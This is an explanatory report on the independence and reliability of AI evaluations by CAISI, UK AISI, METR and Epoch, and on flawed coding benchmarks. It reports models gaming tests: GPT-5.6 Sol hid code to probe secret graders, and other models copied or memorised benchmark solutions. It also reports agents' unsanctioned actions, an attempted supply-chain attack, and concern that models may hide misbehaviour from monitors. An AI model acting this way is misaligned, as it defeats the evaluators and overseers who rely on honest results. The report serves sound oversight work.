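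CAISI and UK AISI agree on GLM-5.2's cyber skill, but their results are not fully independent, because CAISI ran its agent tests with Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI developed. A fault in Inspect could affect both institutes' results in the same way.

Human graders are another possible check. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which the institutes compared human judgements of safety with those of two AI models acting as judges. One judge disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the judges were too lenient. The humans are an imperfect standard too, as Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), which ran a follow-up test on leaks of sensitive data, note that such inconsistencies can come from differing opinions about a task and its context.

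The same exercise tested two models on hacking tasks. The models ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults probably lowered the scores.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Although METR has no product to sell or policy to defend, it could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

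The difficulty was cheating. In one case Sol hid code in a trial submission to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Not at all | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | Over 270 | None given |

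The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

A scoring rule can have such a large effect because METR has few very long tasks and extends a curve beyond them. On this curve, the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length is multiplied by a given amount. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. If the evaluator then counts some doubtful attempts as successes, the 16-hour figure might rise to 75%. The odds would then be 9 to 1 at one hour and 3 to 1 at 16 hours, falling by a factor of three for every sixteenfold increase in length. They would reach 1 to 1 at 256 hours, so reclassifying a quarter of the 16-hour attempts would multiply the horizon by 16.

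Counting cheating as failure measures what Sol did within the rules, but it understates Sol's skill if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol got a passing grade by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

UK AISI also found cheating in Sol, in 12.6% of cyber runs according to The Decoder, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.4. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The two findings are compatible because the 1.5-point gap between the UK AISI rates could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate came from 475 runs, and if Sol had about as many, the gap is smaller than its standard error of 2.2 points. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

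UK AISI and METR responded to cheating differently. UK AISI relies on reviewing records by hand, though its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that pressure to work quickly could make such checks difficult. METR published all three calculations. An official who received only the standard figure of 11.3 hours, with its interval of 5 to 40 hours, would not have known that another defensible rule gave 71 hours.

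METR, an independent evaluator, still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by Sol's developer, OpenAI.

### One faulty test for everyone

Agreement between evaluators can be misleading if they all use the same faulty test. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure for developers, governments and independent groups. For each of its 500 problems, the model receives the old code and a description of the bug, then hidden tests check its fix.

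OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 and published an audit of it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For one problem, a correct repair failed unless the model happened to create a function called `get_annotation`.

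Those 82 problems make up 16% of the set. If they were all impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. In July, CAISI reported 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. These scores don't prove that either model cheated or had memorised answers, because some flawed problems may be very hard but not impossible, and CAISI used a 489-problem version and may have given partial credit. But at this level, a difference of a few points is weak evidence of which model writes better software.

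OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes of a later version of the software.

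OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then also audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound one would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Some broken tasks have tests that are too easy, so incomplete work can pass. Copying could also explain the high scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied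 solutions from the projects' histories.

Non-profits used the test as well. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAISI similarly checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's scores on other benchmarks. Reproducing published scores is a good way to catch mistakes in running a test, but it can't show that the test's answer key is wrong, because two teams that use the same broken tasks will still get closely matching results.

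Test makers also connect government and private evaluation. Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, announced in 2025 that it would be the American institute's first outside evaluator.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and Anthropic's models led on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's July results, so OpenAI's audits deserve some suspicion. However, the audits exposed memorisation by OpenAI's own models and an error in its advice, and the company published examples that others can check. CAISI kept using SWE-bench Verified after the first audit, though alongside its private PortBench.

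### Four parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Four questions separate the main kinds of dependence:

1. Who pays?
2. Who can refuse access to the model?
3. Who chooses the question?
4. Who can stop publication?

In the table, a score of 2 means neither the developer nor the government body making the decision has control, 1 means one of them has partial control, and 0 means one of them has most or all of it. The scores are judgements.

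| Evaluator | Money | Access | Question | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 1: federal money | 1: free for open-weight models, by consent for unreleased ones | 1: the White House ordered the reports on Chinese models; CAISI chose the tests | 0: the administration restricted its reports in June 2026 |
| UK AISI | 1: British government money | 1: as for CAISI | 1: the government sets the remit; staff design the tests | 1: a government office, but one that publishes awkward findings |
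| NSA process | 1: federal money | 0: developers must volunteer | 0: a presidential order limits it to cyber | 0: classified |
| METR | 2: mainly donations | 1: consent needed for unreleased models and raw reasoning | 2: its own tasks | 1: OpenAI could block some conclusions |
| Epoch AI | 1: mainly donations, with some paid work | 2: mostly public data and released models | 2: mostly its own | 2: mostly free to publish |
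| Developers | 0: their own revenue is at stake | 2: full access to their own models | 0: they choose | 0: they choose |

A total score for each row would be misleading, because a single weakness can outweigh several strengths. Developers have the best access, but the public learns only what developers choose to release. CAISI could test an American model accurately and still be unable to publish the result.

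METR's main weakness is that it does not fully control what it publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of agreement.

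Epoch AI depends less on access but has worked for customers with a stake in what it studies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the questions and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards. AISI, a government evaluator, also funded Epoch to interview researchers about how soon AI might automate AI research.

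Philanthropic donors have their own interests, and those who worry about AI catastrophe might prefer to support groups that find reasons to worry. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that considers advanced AI dangerous, has been one of Epoch's largest funders. It is also the primary funder of Transformer, which did much of the reporting on CAISI's lack of influence. However, METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is some evidence against such a bias, though one reassuring report can't settle the matter.

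### What each side does better

Government testers have three main advantages. Developers often give them models before release, they can get versions with safeguards removed, and some know from classified sources how real attacks work. Only the classified knowledge is hard for a private group to match. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, apparently one with fewer safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. UK AISI, by contrast, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating.

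Early access can also be too short to be of much use. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes that the institutes tested o1 during a limited period. An outside group that waits for the release can test for months and repeat any test whose result it doubts, but by then the model is already on sale.

Classified knowledge matters most for a test's validity, meaning how well it measures the real threat. An NSA officer may know which step of an intrusion usually defeats foreign hackers, and can test whether a model helps with it. An outsider has to guess that step from published incidents, so the outsider's test may be less relevant to the threat, though it may also be more repeatable because anyone can run it.

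Independent evaluators are generally better at showing their methods and admitting mistakes. METR told readers of its report on Sol not to rely on the report's main number. Doing the same would be awkward for a government office whose minister had asked for a number. Government institutes can be open too. UK AISI disclosed its agents' unsanctioned actions during a cyber test, and in October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It has been slower to publish its overall findings. Its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of testing.

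Governments could share more about their evaluations, as independent evaluators do, without revealing secrets. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, except for dangerous data and details of how to get around safeguards.

### Separating the commissioner from the author

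A body can order a study without controlling its findings. GAO audited the supercomputer rules at a senator's request, which gave the audit some independence from the departments that wrote the rules. Three newer arrangements are meant to provide similar independence for AI.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the published evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and UK AISI coordinates the work. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, nominate experts to advise the writers, but the writers decide what it says. The report is therefore more independent in its conclusions than in its funding or administration.

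The report's main limitation is that it summarises existing evidence. Its writers cannot rerun the NSA's test or look inside a developer's company. If most published studies use a benchmark with broken tasks, even a careful summary may repeat the error unless someone has already found it. A large review also takes months to write, while a new version of a model can change estimates of its cyber skill within weeks. The report is better suited to explaining what researchers agree on than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

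**Embedded evaluators** address the lack of access by working inside a developer's company, where they can examine incidents, internal tools and models that customers never see. METR argues that testing a model before release cannot show whether it has merely learned to hide misbehaviour from its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. When METR evaluated Sol, it was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared several incidents, but an embedded evaluator could check whether there were others.

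METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what such work might cover, including whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught. The developer still decides whom to admit and can usually end the arrangement. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows that an evaluator may learn a lot but be free to publish little of it. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may also become reluctant to embarrass them. A fixed term and a right to publish conclusions about risk, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets, would help more than an informal understanding about how the developer will use its veto.

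If the law required audits, developers could not refuse them. Illinois' SB 315 is one such state measure. A draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have CAISI license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier models. Transformer reports that developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Even when audits are compulsory, a strict auditor risks losing work to a lenient one if companies pick and pay their own auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord will also choose their auditors, and no law requires them to be audited. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers. Auditors would then depend on the regulator rather than the companies for work, much as the federal research centres proposed for checking the NSA's tests would depend on the agencies that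 sponsor them.

The value of an audit also depends on what it checks. Many audits check whether a company did what it promised, which is easier to establish than whether its models are safe. OpenAI describes tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. It used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified as one measure of that progress. An auditor in 2025 could have confirmed that OpenAI ran the benchmark as planned without noticing that many of the remaining problems had faulty tests. Finding these faults took at least six engineers per problem, so a law that requires audits would also have to give auditors enough time and money to examine the tests.
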